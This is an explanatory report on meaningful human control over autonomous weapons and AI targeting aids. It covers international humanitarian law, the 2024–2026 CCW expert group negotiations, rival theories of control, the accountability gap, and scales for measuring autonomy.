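# Meaningful human control over military AI: predictability, error rates and degree of autonomy

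## Autonomous weapons, AI targeting aids and the law of war

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI targeting aid, which specialists usually call a decision-support system, is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who decides whether to attack. Armed forces already use both. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can track and fire on an incoming missile without an operator's order for each shot. AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) that countries are now developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Much of the public argument is about meaningful human control, the demand that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force to make it their own decision.

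Turning that demand into a rule means choosing what to limit or measure, which depends on what the software does. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, argues that it is only useful to ask whether particular systems are acceptable in war, not whether AI in general is. It distinguishes between software that processes intelligence, software that recommends targets, and weapons that attack by themselves.

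### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy the truck-mounted rocket launchers that have been shelling a town. A commander sets that objective and rules out certain places, such as hospitals, in advance. Then a sensor, such as a drone's camera, picks up an object on a road. Someone has to work out whether it is a launcher or a flatbed truck loaded with irrigation pipe, fix its position, and follow it if it moves. Someone must then judge whether it is a lawful target, whether it is worth attacking now, which weapon to use, and what the explosion would do to people nearby. A crew fires. Afterwards someone studies the result and decides whether to strike again. Military manuals divide this "targeting cycle" in different ways. A common American version is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

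When people do all the work of targeting, an analyst watches the video, an intelligence officer compares it with other reports, a legal adviser may comment, and a commander approves the attack. This process is slow, which is a large part of why armies want software, but it also gives people several chances to object.

A loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into, could also do this job. Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, which homes on the emissions of air-defence radars, is a well-known example. To attack the launchers, the crew would load a target profile, the sensor pattern that triggers the weapon, which in this case is the shape and heat of a particular vehicle. They would also set a search area and a time limit. After launch, the munition would detect, identify, select and attack targets by itself. The crew would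 have decided, before anyone had seen the target, to destroy any launcher in that area in the next two hours, say. They would not know which truck the munition would hit, when it would strike, or who would be standing beside the truck.

An AI targeting aid can be used with an ordinary weapon. Software searches drone footage, satellite pictures and intercepted signals, marks an object as a probable launcher, and adds it to a list with a score. More ambitious versions also suggest a weapon and a time for the strike. An officer approves or rejects the entry, and a crew carries out the strike. The officer does consider each target, but largely sees what the software has selected and labelled. If the software has marked a truck carrying pipes as a launcher and the officer has thirty seconds to decide, the approval may be little more than a formality.

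*Stop Saying “AI”* distinguishes between targeting aids that process intelligence and those that recommend targets. Software of the first kind might count the vehicles in a thousand hours of video and leave an analyst to draw conclusions, whereas a recommended target is already a conclusion. A counting error can still contribute to a strike several steps later, when nobody remembers that a machine produced the figure.

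*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the human roles, risks of unintended harm and legal issues associated with the two technologies across the phases of the targeting cycle. Such comparisons are fairly new. Most earlier discussion dealt with autonomous weapons, and Dorsey and Bo (2025) complain in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support systems have had comparatively little attention.

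In practice, autonomous weapons and AI targeting aids can be hard to tell apart. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari describes networks in which a sensor captures data, a program analyses the data, and the output feeds a weapon. The tasks of identifying, validating and attacking a target may shift between parts of the network as circumstances change. The same program could then be a targeting aid while an officer reads its list of targets, and part of an autonomous weapon later that day if the list goes straight to the munition.

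### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to loitering munitions just as it does to rifles. Three of its rules govern nearly every question about targeting. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out in detail, and states outside the protocol, including the United States, accept their core as customary law.

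*Distinction* means that attackers may attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. The rocket launcher is a lawful target, but the truck with the irrigation pipe is not, even if the two look similar from 3,000 metres.

*Proportionality* prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander who finds an empty, broken-down launcher against the wall of an occupied apartment block, and expects dozens of residents to die in the blast, may not attack it. If the same launcher were loaded and minutes from firing on a town, destroying it would offer a much greater advantage, so the attack might be lawful. Lives and military advantage have no common unit. A program that recognises launchers very well cannot be used to judge proportionality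 unless someone has also found a way to specify what destroying a particular launcher is worth that day.

*Precautions* are the practical steps that planners and attackers must take to protect civilians: checking that the target is what they think it is, choosing weapons and times that spare bystanders, and cancelling an attack if it turns out to be a mistake. If a launcher stands beside a market at noon but will be on an empty road by dusk, and the delay would do little harm, the army should wait. A crew watching a video link can also break off in the last seconds if a bus appears, but a crew can't call back a munition that has no radio link, so it has to build all its precautions into the target profile, the area and the time limit before release.

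These duties fall on people and states. A munition cannot break the law or be tried in court. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), a working draft dated 18 December 2025, states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". It adds that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons at all times, because they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

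The rule of distinction applies to the commander who sends out an autonomous weapon, not to the weapon itself. Whether the commander can comply depends on what they know about the weapon and the place where it will be used. A commander might lawfully use a crude munition over open sea that holds only enemy warships, but might break the law by using a far better one over a city. Similarly, an officer using a targeting aid must still verify the target, and a high score from the aid does not discharge that duty.

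Governments broadly agree that IHL covers these weapons but disagree about whether it is enough. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most governments at the November conference took the other side, holding that the drafters of the existing rules did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The examples above give some support to each side. The three rules apply to the loitering munition without any change of wording, but they do not specify how long it may search, how large the area may be, or how often it may be wrong.

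Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a legal weapons review, or often just an "Article 36 review". Article 36 is also a British campaign group, named after the provision, which brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. A footnote to "Article 36, 2013" almost certainly refers to a paper by the group.

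### The convention and its expert group

The main forum for new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. Its full title refers to weapons that may be excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects. The convention's prohibitions and restrictions are in attached protocols, which cover weapons including landmines, booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any new treaty rules on autonomous weapons made in this forum would probably become another protocol.

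Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the parties set up the expert group in 2016 to continue the work of earlier informal meetings. The word "experts" is slightly misleading, because the members are government delegations. Any party may take part, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups and academics contribute without being members. Between 2024 and 2026 the group held 30 days of formal meetings under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who revised a "rolling text" as delegations argued. The group deals with weapons that attack without an operator's intervention. This excludes targeting aids that only advise a person, although much of what delegations discuss would apply equally to them.

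The group works by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. This gives every state something close to a veto. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 70 of the 128 parties in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, but this majority was not enough to obtain a mandate for one in November.

Because decisions require consensus, a dispute over one word can also lead to the loss of a whole provision, even one that most delegations could have accepted with either wording. The December 2025 draft contained a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. On 3 September 2026 the chair deleted a paragraph on manufacture. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*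 (2026) transcript that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it.

The 2026 elements for a possible future instrument, adopted on 4 September, describe autonomous weapons, restate how international humanitarian law applies to them, call for human control and judgement, and list measures on risk and accountability. They do not bind any state, and the group's mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

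The word "must", which appears in several paragraphs, does not change this. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day that it read each "must" as referring to obligations a state already has, and that these may be fewer for countries that, like Türkiye, are not party to Additional Protocol I. The elements may still matter a good deal as a record of what 128 governments chose not to oppose and as a starting point for drafting. The group now has until the end of 2028 to produce an instrument.

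Anyone quoting the text needs to check which version they have, because paragraph numbers changed between versions, sometimes overnight. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, alongside draft reports of 7 July and 3 September and rolling texts of December 2025 and June 2026. The date can also be confusing, because the final session ran into the early hours of 5 September after the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting finish on its official last day.

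### Autonomy, predictability and error

A rule on these systems could set how autonomous they may be, how predictable they must be, or how often they may err. The *degree of autonomy* is how much of the attack the system carries out without a person. *Predictability* is how well the people responsible can anticipate what it will do, and with what effects, in the conditions of its use. The *error rate* is how often it gets the target wrong, especially through a false engagement, in which it attacks something that is not a lawful target because it mistook it for one. These properties can vary separately, as the loitering munition shows, although people often talk as if a more autonomous weapon must be less predictable and less accurate.

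One version of the munition sends video to an operator, who must confirm the target before it dives. Removing that confirmation makes the munition much more autonomous. Its recognition software mistakes pipe trucks for launchers exactly as often as before, but an operator no longer has the chance to catch some of those mistakes. Predictability can fall a long way even when the software and the degree of autonomy stay the same. The crew can say fairly precisely what the autonomous version might hit if it flies for ten minutes over a small valley that the army has watched for a week, but not if it flies for six hours over a busy district.

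An error rate can be misleading on its own. Suppose testers show the munition's software 1,000 pictures of vehicles and it gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 2 per cent. If the mistakes are random, the crew can expect a rate of about 2 per cent in the field, provided conditions there resemble the test. But if those 20 were the only pictures with snow in them, the rate could approach 100 per cent in a winter campaign, and every munition with the same software would fail in the same way at the same time. If nobody had noticed the pattern, a system that was accurate in testing would have failed in a way its users did not foresee. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, similarly expect bias to appear in more complex and subtle ways than the policy debate usually assumes.

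An anti-personnel mine is a simple weapon that explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. The soldier who lays it knows precisely how it will behave and, if it is on a path to a village well, can also foresee who is likely to step on it. But the mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, so a rule that required only predictability would permit a wholly indiscriminate weapon.

The negotiators have touched on predictability, error rates and degree of autonomy without setting a numerical limit for any of them. The December 2025 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires, which comes close to a predictability test. It contained no maximum error rate and no scale of autonomy. To keep effects under control, it would have limited the types of target, the duration,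 the area and the number of attacks. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version omits the references to predictability and reliability.

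## What makes human control meaningful

In 2013 the British government was assuring Parliament that its weapons would always operate under human control. That April, the campaign group Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that ministers needed to explain what they counted as control. The group asked them to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and diplomats and campaigners soon took up the phrase at the UN meetings in Geneva.

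Article 36 (2016) based the idea of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. The second premise is why the term includes the word "meaningful".

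Two versions of the rocket-launcher example help compare the theories. In the first, the officer has thirty seconds to approve a target and sees only a map position, the word "launcher" and a button marked "approve". He has no video and does not know how often the software makes mistakes. In the second, a commander releases a loitering munition for ten minutes over a small valley that her troops have watched for a week. They have seen launchers there but no civilian traffic. The munition has no radio link, so she cannot intervene after releasing it.

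According to the main theories, the commander has more control than the officer, even though the officer can refuse any strike. The theories differ on whether the commander has enough.

### What each account requires

Article 36's 2016 list has four key elements: the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent; the user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; people must be able to judge and act in time, with "a potential for timely intervention"; and someone must be accountable. The officer lacks the information that the second element requires. The commander does well on the first two elements but falls short on the third, because she gave up any chance to intervene when she released the munition. It is unclear whether this means she lacked meaningful control, since Article 36 offered the list as a framework for discussion and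 did not claim to settle which form of control is sufficient. The phrase "individual attacks" in the 2013 wording is easy to apply to one munition with one warhead, but a commander who releases forty munitions might describe everything they hit in the valley as a single attack.

In a 2015 primer published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued that any definition should begin with the control that armed forces have in practice. Their starting point was older weapons such as artillery shells, which nobody can recall after firing. They proposed three conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, allow effective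 control. The officer fails the first two. The commander meets all three if her army has tested the munition and trained her properly. The comparison with a shell has limits, because a shell lands on a chosen spot within a minute or so, whereas a munition that searches for hours may attack something that was not there when the crew launched it.

The most developed philosophical theory is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They adapted an account of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control what they do if they act from a decision-making process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Someone who would stop walking if they saw a good reason to stop is in control of the walk, and a sleepwalker is not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to whole systems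 of people, machines and procedures, and laid down two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing*: it is possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person, in design or use, who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

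Applying the tracking condition means asking what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose the object on the officer's screen is a pipe truck that the software has mislabelled. His army has a strong reason not to destroy it, but he will approve the strike anyway. Tracking fails even though a person takes part in every decision. The officer does not meet the tracing condition either, although whoever designed the procedure may.

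The commander's case easily meets the tracing condition, but whether it meets the tracking condition depends on what could enter the valley. If a school bus could stop beside a launcher, the commander would want the munition to hold off, but it would strike anyway. If her troops have closed the road, the munition has less need to recognise buses. Asking about tracking seems better than asking whether she can intervene, because it addresses what could go wrong during those ten minutes. But the theory gives no threshold for how unlikely an event must be before a commander may ignore it, so it is hard to turn into a rule.

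The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) took a more practical approach in a joint project, whose central question was what type and degree of human control is needed in practice (SIPRI, 2020). According to a United Nations transcript from early September 2026, the ICRC told the expert group that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that international humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

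The ICRC would achieve this by banning the autonomous weapons that are hardest to control and restricting the rest. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about the July draft, proposes banning autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people and confining the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning can be a lawful target because of its use, but it may be a civilian object again by the time a munition locates it. A rocket launcher remains military, so the commander meets this restriction.

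The ICRC wanted to keep all the control measures in paragraph 36 of the July draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, lists the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon as one of those measures. On a strict reading, a munition without a radio link would not comply, unless a timer that disarms it after ten minutes counts as deactivation.

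Article 36 has since put more emphasis on understanding. In early 2025, its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* identified two major omissions from the draft, one of which was a requirement that users adequately understand a system and its potential effects in context. The group approved of several elements already in the draft, including informed moral and legal assessments, predictability, limits on targets and area, and a ban on changing the system without meaningful human control. None of these requires intervention after launch, so the commander does better than under the 2016 list, but the officer fails again. The group also warned that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make a human decision nominal.

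### Rival wordings

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The UN drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both phrases let the standard vary with the situation, and the main dispute is over the word "control".

Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, records how delegations distinguished judgement from control at an online meeting in May 2025. The United Kingdom described judgement as the ability to decide what to do, including where, when and how to use a weapon. It described control as the means of ensuring human intervention across the weapon's life cycle and of controlling its effects. South Africa also associated judgement with authorising a weapon's use and control with operating it. By these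 definitions, the officer has some control, in the form of a veto, but exercises hardly any judgement. The commander controlled the attack beforehand by choosing the valley and the time limit, but she has no control once the munition is in the air. She would still easily meet a rule that mentioned only judgement, because she exercised a good deal of it.

At the same meeting the United States objected that human control is not a requirement of IHL but one of several ways to comply with it. It argued that combining the two terms in a single standard would lead states to interpret it according to their own policies. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) adds that the United States also fears a fixed standard would hamper its forces against adversaries who do not follow one. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith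 human judgement and care" instead.

In the United Nations debate that September, Pakistan explained the problem with "care", which is a standard of conduct rather than a capacity to act. A commander who plans diligently would satisfy a rule that requires only care, even if she could not constrain the weapon. Pakistan thought the two sides were closer than they seemed, because that morning the United States had proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use.

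The American requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgement also sets no minimum. The Lieber Institute article cites reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target suggested by the Lavender system. It acknowledges that American doctrine differs, but argues that "appropriate levels" can turn into nominal oversight when there are too many targets to consider.

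"Context-appropriate" is open to a similar complaint. Varella reports that Brazil called it an elegant way to recognise that control depends on the weapon, the environment and the mission. Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful". Ireland suggested that systems over the open sea might need less direct control than systems in a city. Human Rights Watch thought this was backwards, because the level of control people have should determine where they may use the weapon. It also worried that armed forces would not keep a weapon away from towns once they had it.

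According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the Chair moved the phrase "human judgment and control" from the part of the draft on existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. In September 2026 he proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The United Nations transcript shows that Israel welcomed the change because some readers might take the old wording to mean continuous control over the weapon's operation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it might suggest a machine controlling itself. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

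### Control before and during an attack

In May 2025, the Chair asked whether compliance with IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany were among those that answered no. Varella records Germany's view that people will mostly exercise control before those stages. France relied on rules of engagement and limits on the mission, but added that some situations would require more direct control, such as the ability to deactivate the system when feasible. Russia also accepted indirect control and wanted each state to choose the methods. Austria held that people always need control, in both development and engagement, and that indirect control differs from direct control in quality as well as timing.

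Human Rights Watch found the question hard to answer because nobody had defined "direct" and "indirect". A kill switch gives an operator little control if there is no time to use it, and limits set in advance become less useful as the situation changes. Human Rights Watch therefore wanted people to exercise control at the time of the attack, not long before. This fits an argument in its 2016 paper with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, that decisions to use force need "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. The commander can exercise that judgement about the valley as it is at launch. She probably knows enough if the limit is ten minutes, but with a ten-hour limit the situation she judged might no longer exist.

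In September 2026, states at the United Nations debated a clause in the Chair's proposal that allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Norway feared that this made a decision before activation sufficient in every case. It pointed out that Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control, which would be impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway disagreed with that reading and said that people must be able to apply a new judgement whenever the law requires one.

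Norway's answer works for many weapons, but it fits the commander's case less well. If the law requires her to reassess during those ten minutes, she cannot act on the result. Her choice of munition would be defensible only if she could be confident at launch that she would not need to reassess.

The elements adopted in 2026 require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, the Chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the elements also specify how people exercise this judgement and control, and list measures for doing so. The paragraph on control was number 36 in the July draft and 35 in the 3 September draft.

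The elements include a related requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This partly supplies what Article 36 had found missing. But when the Chair introduced the draft of 3 September at the United Nations session, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so he had changed the text to ensure only that people can understand. A weapon might meet that requirement even if the officer using it did not understand how it worked.

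Türkiye also told the United Nations meeting on its last day, before the adoption, that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The point about constant control was hardly controversial by then, since Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC had all said they were not demanding it. The point about legal standards matters more, because if control is only a means of complying with existing law, a state can argue that it needs no particular form of control as long as the attack itself is lawful.

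### Whether the phrase is too vague to regulate

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, observed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the principle had won broad support without any consensus on what it required. The UN's longer phrase did not resolve this. Russia called it subjective, and South Korea asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation if it stayed in the text. Without an agreed definition, a government could endorse meaningful human control and change nothing. The officer's army, for example, could truthfully say that a person approves every strike.

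One reply is that law often works with open standards. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and IHL prohibits "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, describes proportionality as a judgement based on values and the particular situation rather than numbers or technical indicators, and concludes that at least a minimum of human control is indispensable. Crootof also saw benefits in imprecision, which can help states agree and leave room for new technology. She proposed using existing humanitarian law as the minimum standard for interpreting "meaningful human control".

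The comparison with negligence is only partly reassuring, because courts have given "reasonable care" a fairly definite meaning through a huge number of cases. They seldom hear disputes about proportionality in war, and the armed forces hold most of the evidence. States would have to supply the detail another way. Austria suggested an annex of good practices. Article 36 defended the contested terms as "overarching shorthand" for the human element, and said more specific rules would give them substance. According to Varella, the United States answered that the shorthand would only cause confusion and that the group should write down the specific measures.

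The American objection has force if the phrase is the whole rule, but less if it states the purpose of more detailed rules, because a purpose helps when a new weapon falls outside the details. The phrase is also less empty than its critics suggest. The accounts above come from campaigners, defence analysts, philosophers and humanitarian lawyers, yet all of them reject the officer's approval as meaningful control. They disagree about the commander, and in her case a regulator would have to specify for how long, over what area and against which targets she may give up the ability to intervene. Human Rights Watch has argued that the content of the requirement matters more than whether states call it "meaningful" or "context-appropriate".

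### The accountability gap and the moral crumple zone

If the commander's munition destroys a pipe truck that nobody expected in the valley and kills the driver, prosecutors may find no one to charge. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and neither the commander nor the programmers intended to hit a civilian. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but a munition cannot commit a crime. Scholars call this the accountability gap, or responsibility gap. *Killer Robots* (2007), an influential paper by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that it could be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for what an autonomous weapon did, and pointless to blame the machine.

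Governments disagree about whether there is a gap in the law. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that, as the Chair described it, the case for new rules is that they would bridge "supposed accountability gaps". The American position, according to the Lieber Institute article, is that responsibility always remains with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapon. This is right but incomplete. A state also remains responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, but it is possible that no individual had the knowledge and intent that a criminal conviction requires. The same difficulty arises when ordinary weapons malfunction, but it could arise more often with autonomous weapons because the people who launch them may not know which object the weapons will attack.

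Many supporters of human control see it as a way to ensure accountability. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the expert group in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons systems. Panama argued in September that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. The tracing condition has the same aim, but it also requires the responsible person to understand the system. Without that requirement, a rule that someone must approve each attack could let investigators identify who approved it even if nobody had real control.

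The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when a complex automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' errors and paid less attention to the design of the systems.

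The officer with the "approve" button is in much the same position. If he authorises a strike on a pipe truck, the records will show his name and the time of his decision. He may deserve some blame for approving a target he knew nothing about. But other people chose the software, left out the video and set the thirty-second limit. If an investigation ended with him, the next officer would have to make decisions using the same screen.

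## Measuring the degree of autonomy

The officer has less real control over an attack than the commander, although his targeting software is less autonomous than her munition. A regulator who wants to limit autonomy would first need a way to measure it, and most of the available scales come from engineers who were designing control rooms and cockpits, not drafting treaties.

### Three scales and one gun

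The most familiar scale has three levels. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a person *on the loop*, it attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people *out of the loop*, it attacks without supervision. Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* brought these labels into the public argument in November 2012. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, credit the report with starting a lively debate over whether taking people out of the loop is lawful.

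Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a finer scale in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the wording that later engineers generally use, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
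7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The levels on Sheridan's scale measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many choices the person sees, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, which makes no difference to bystanders near the target. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the descriptions.

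A single number also does not show which part of the job the machine is doing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the job into four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. The level of automation at each stage is rated separately, from low to high. The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far, mainly by considering the effect on people, such as whether operators become complacent or lose track of the situation.

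The Phalanx gun went into production in the same year that Sheridan and Verplank published their scale. In its automatic mode it searches the sky, detects an object, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed it. The crew can order it to hold fire. It also has a mode in which a sailor must authorise firing. The three scales give these ratings:

| Scale | Automatic mode | Sailor authorises firing |
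|---|---|---|
| Loop | On the loop | In the loop |
| Ten levels | 6 or 7 | 5 |
| Four stages | High at all four | High for gathering, analysis and action; middling for decision |

The rating of the automatic mode on the second scale depends on whether the crew has time to use its veto. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers six kilometres in twenty seconds, and one flying at twice the speed of sound covers it in about nine. A sailor who is already watching the right screen might stop the gun in twenty seconds, but nine is probably too short, so level 7 is more accurate for the faster missile. Both situations have the same label on the loop scale. That label changes to "out of the loop" if the sailor leaves the console, even though the gun is unchanged.

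The scales differ more seriously on the second mode. "In the loop" covers both the sailor and a soldier aiming a rifle. The four-stage profile shows how different they are, because the sailor knows about the approaching object only through the gun's radar and computer. Only one of the four ratings changed when the crew switched modes. The profile is the most useful of the three scales for a regulator because it shows where a person still contributes something, but a legal threshold needs a single rating rather than four.

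Christopher Wickens, one of the model's inventors, combines stages and levels into a "degree of automation", which rises with the level at each stage and with how late in the sequence the automation comes. His *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) defends the approach against David Kaber, who doubted its use in design. According to the model, more automation tends to improve performance while everything works and to leave people less able to cope when it fails. That is a good reason to look harder at highly automated weapons, but it does not show what degree of automation makes a weapon unacceptable. The measure also does not account for where a weapon is used, so a Phalanx would get the same score in mid-ocean as beside the approach path to an airport.

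### The approach by function

Most governments in the Geneva talks no longer try to grade a weapon's autonomy. They use a functional approach, in which a regulator asks only whether the weapon performs certain tasks by itself. The ICRC introduced the idea of "critical functions" in 2014 because modern weapons automate many tasks that raise no concern, including navigation and self-diagnosis. A drone that takes off, flies and lands by itself but fires only on its pilot's command would score quite high on some scales of autonomy but would not be an autonomous weapon system.

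The ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapons by two functions, selecting and engaging targets, because when a weapon does both by itself, its surroundings and a generalised target profile trigger the strike.

The expert group took years to agree on the list of functions. The November 2024 draft covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, wording the Congressional Research Service (2025) considered similar to the Pentagon's definition. The Chair removed "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it, but restored it that December. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) attributes the difficulty to two readings of the word. Some delegations took identification to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others seemed to mean drawing up the profile. Under the second reading, hardly any weapon would meet the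 definition, since people draw up the profiles.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates, from detecting an object to legally classifying it as a military objective. He thinks the dispute over verbs was misconceived, because people always choose the class of target and build the profile, so neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated. He prefers the wording "select and engage", with selection including identification. The important distinction is between the tasks people complete before activation and those they leave to the weapon.

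His proposal would also deal with a loophole. If a weapon must perform all three functions by itself to count as autonomous, an army could have a person approve whatever the software proposes for one of them and say that the weapon is not autonomous. The July 2024 draft addressed this by including weapons that need only "nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) supported the clause as a guard against bad-faith interpretations.

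### Paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements

The group eventually defined a lethal autonomous weapon system in paragraph 25 of the report it adopted on 4 September 2026. In the adopted version, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, such a system combines at least one weapon with technological components "operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement "results in loss of life" and takes place "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The defining sentence has no equivalent of the clause on nominal input.

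On the last day, before the group adopted the report, the Chair read out an interpretation of the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he stressed that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals to include those criteria but did not adopt them. "Capable of" is therefore broad enough to cover a Phalanx whose crew has chosen to authorise every shot, because the system still has an automatic mode.

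The phrase "loss of life" remains from a dispute of about a decade over the word "lethal", which is in the group's mandate. Varella lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that wanted to keep the word. Brazil, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland and many others thought it unnecessary, partly because IHL does not classify weapons by whether they kill. The Chair recorded that "capable of" also governs the manner of engagement, so a munition that could kill a launcher's crew counts even if the crew is absent when it strikes. This rules out most of the argument that a weapon falls outside the paragraph whenever it hits an empty vehicle, which the adopted words alone could suggest.

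In his EJIL: Talk! article, Aurel Sari objects mainly to the phrase "operating together". The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had "functionally integrated combination", and the June 2026 draft also required functional integration. Sari took this to mean that a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data. The Chair maintained that "operating together" means the same thing and that delegations are less likely to interpret it differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because equipment can operate together with a weapon much more loosely than a launcher does with its missile.

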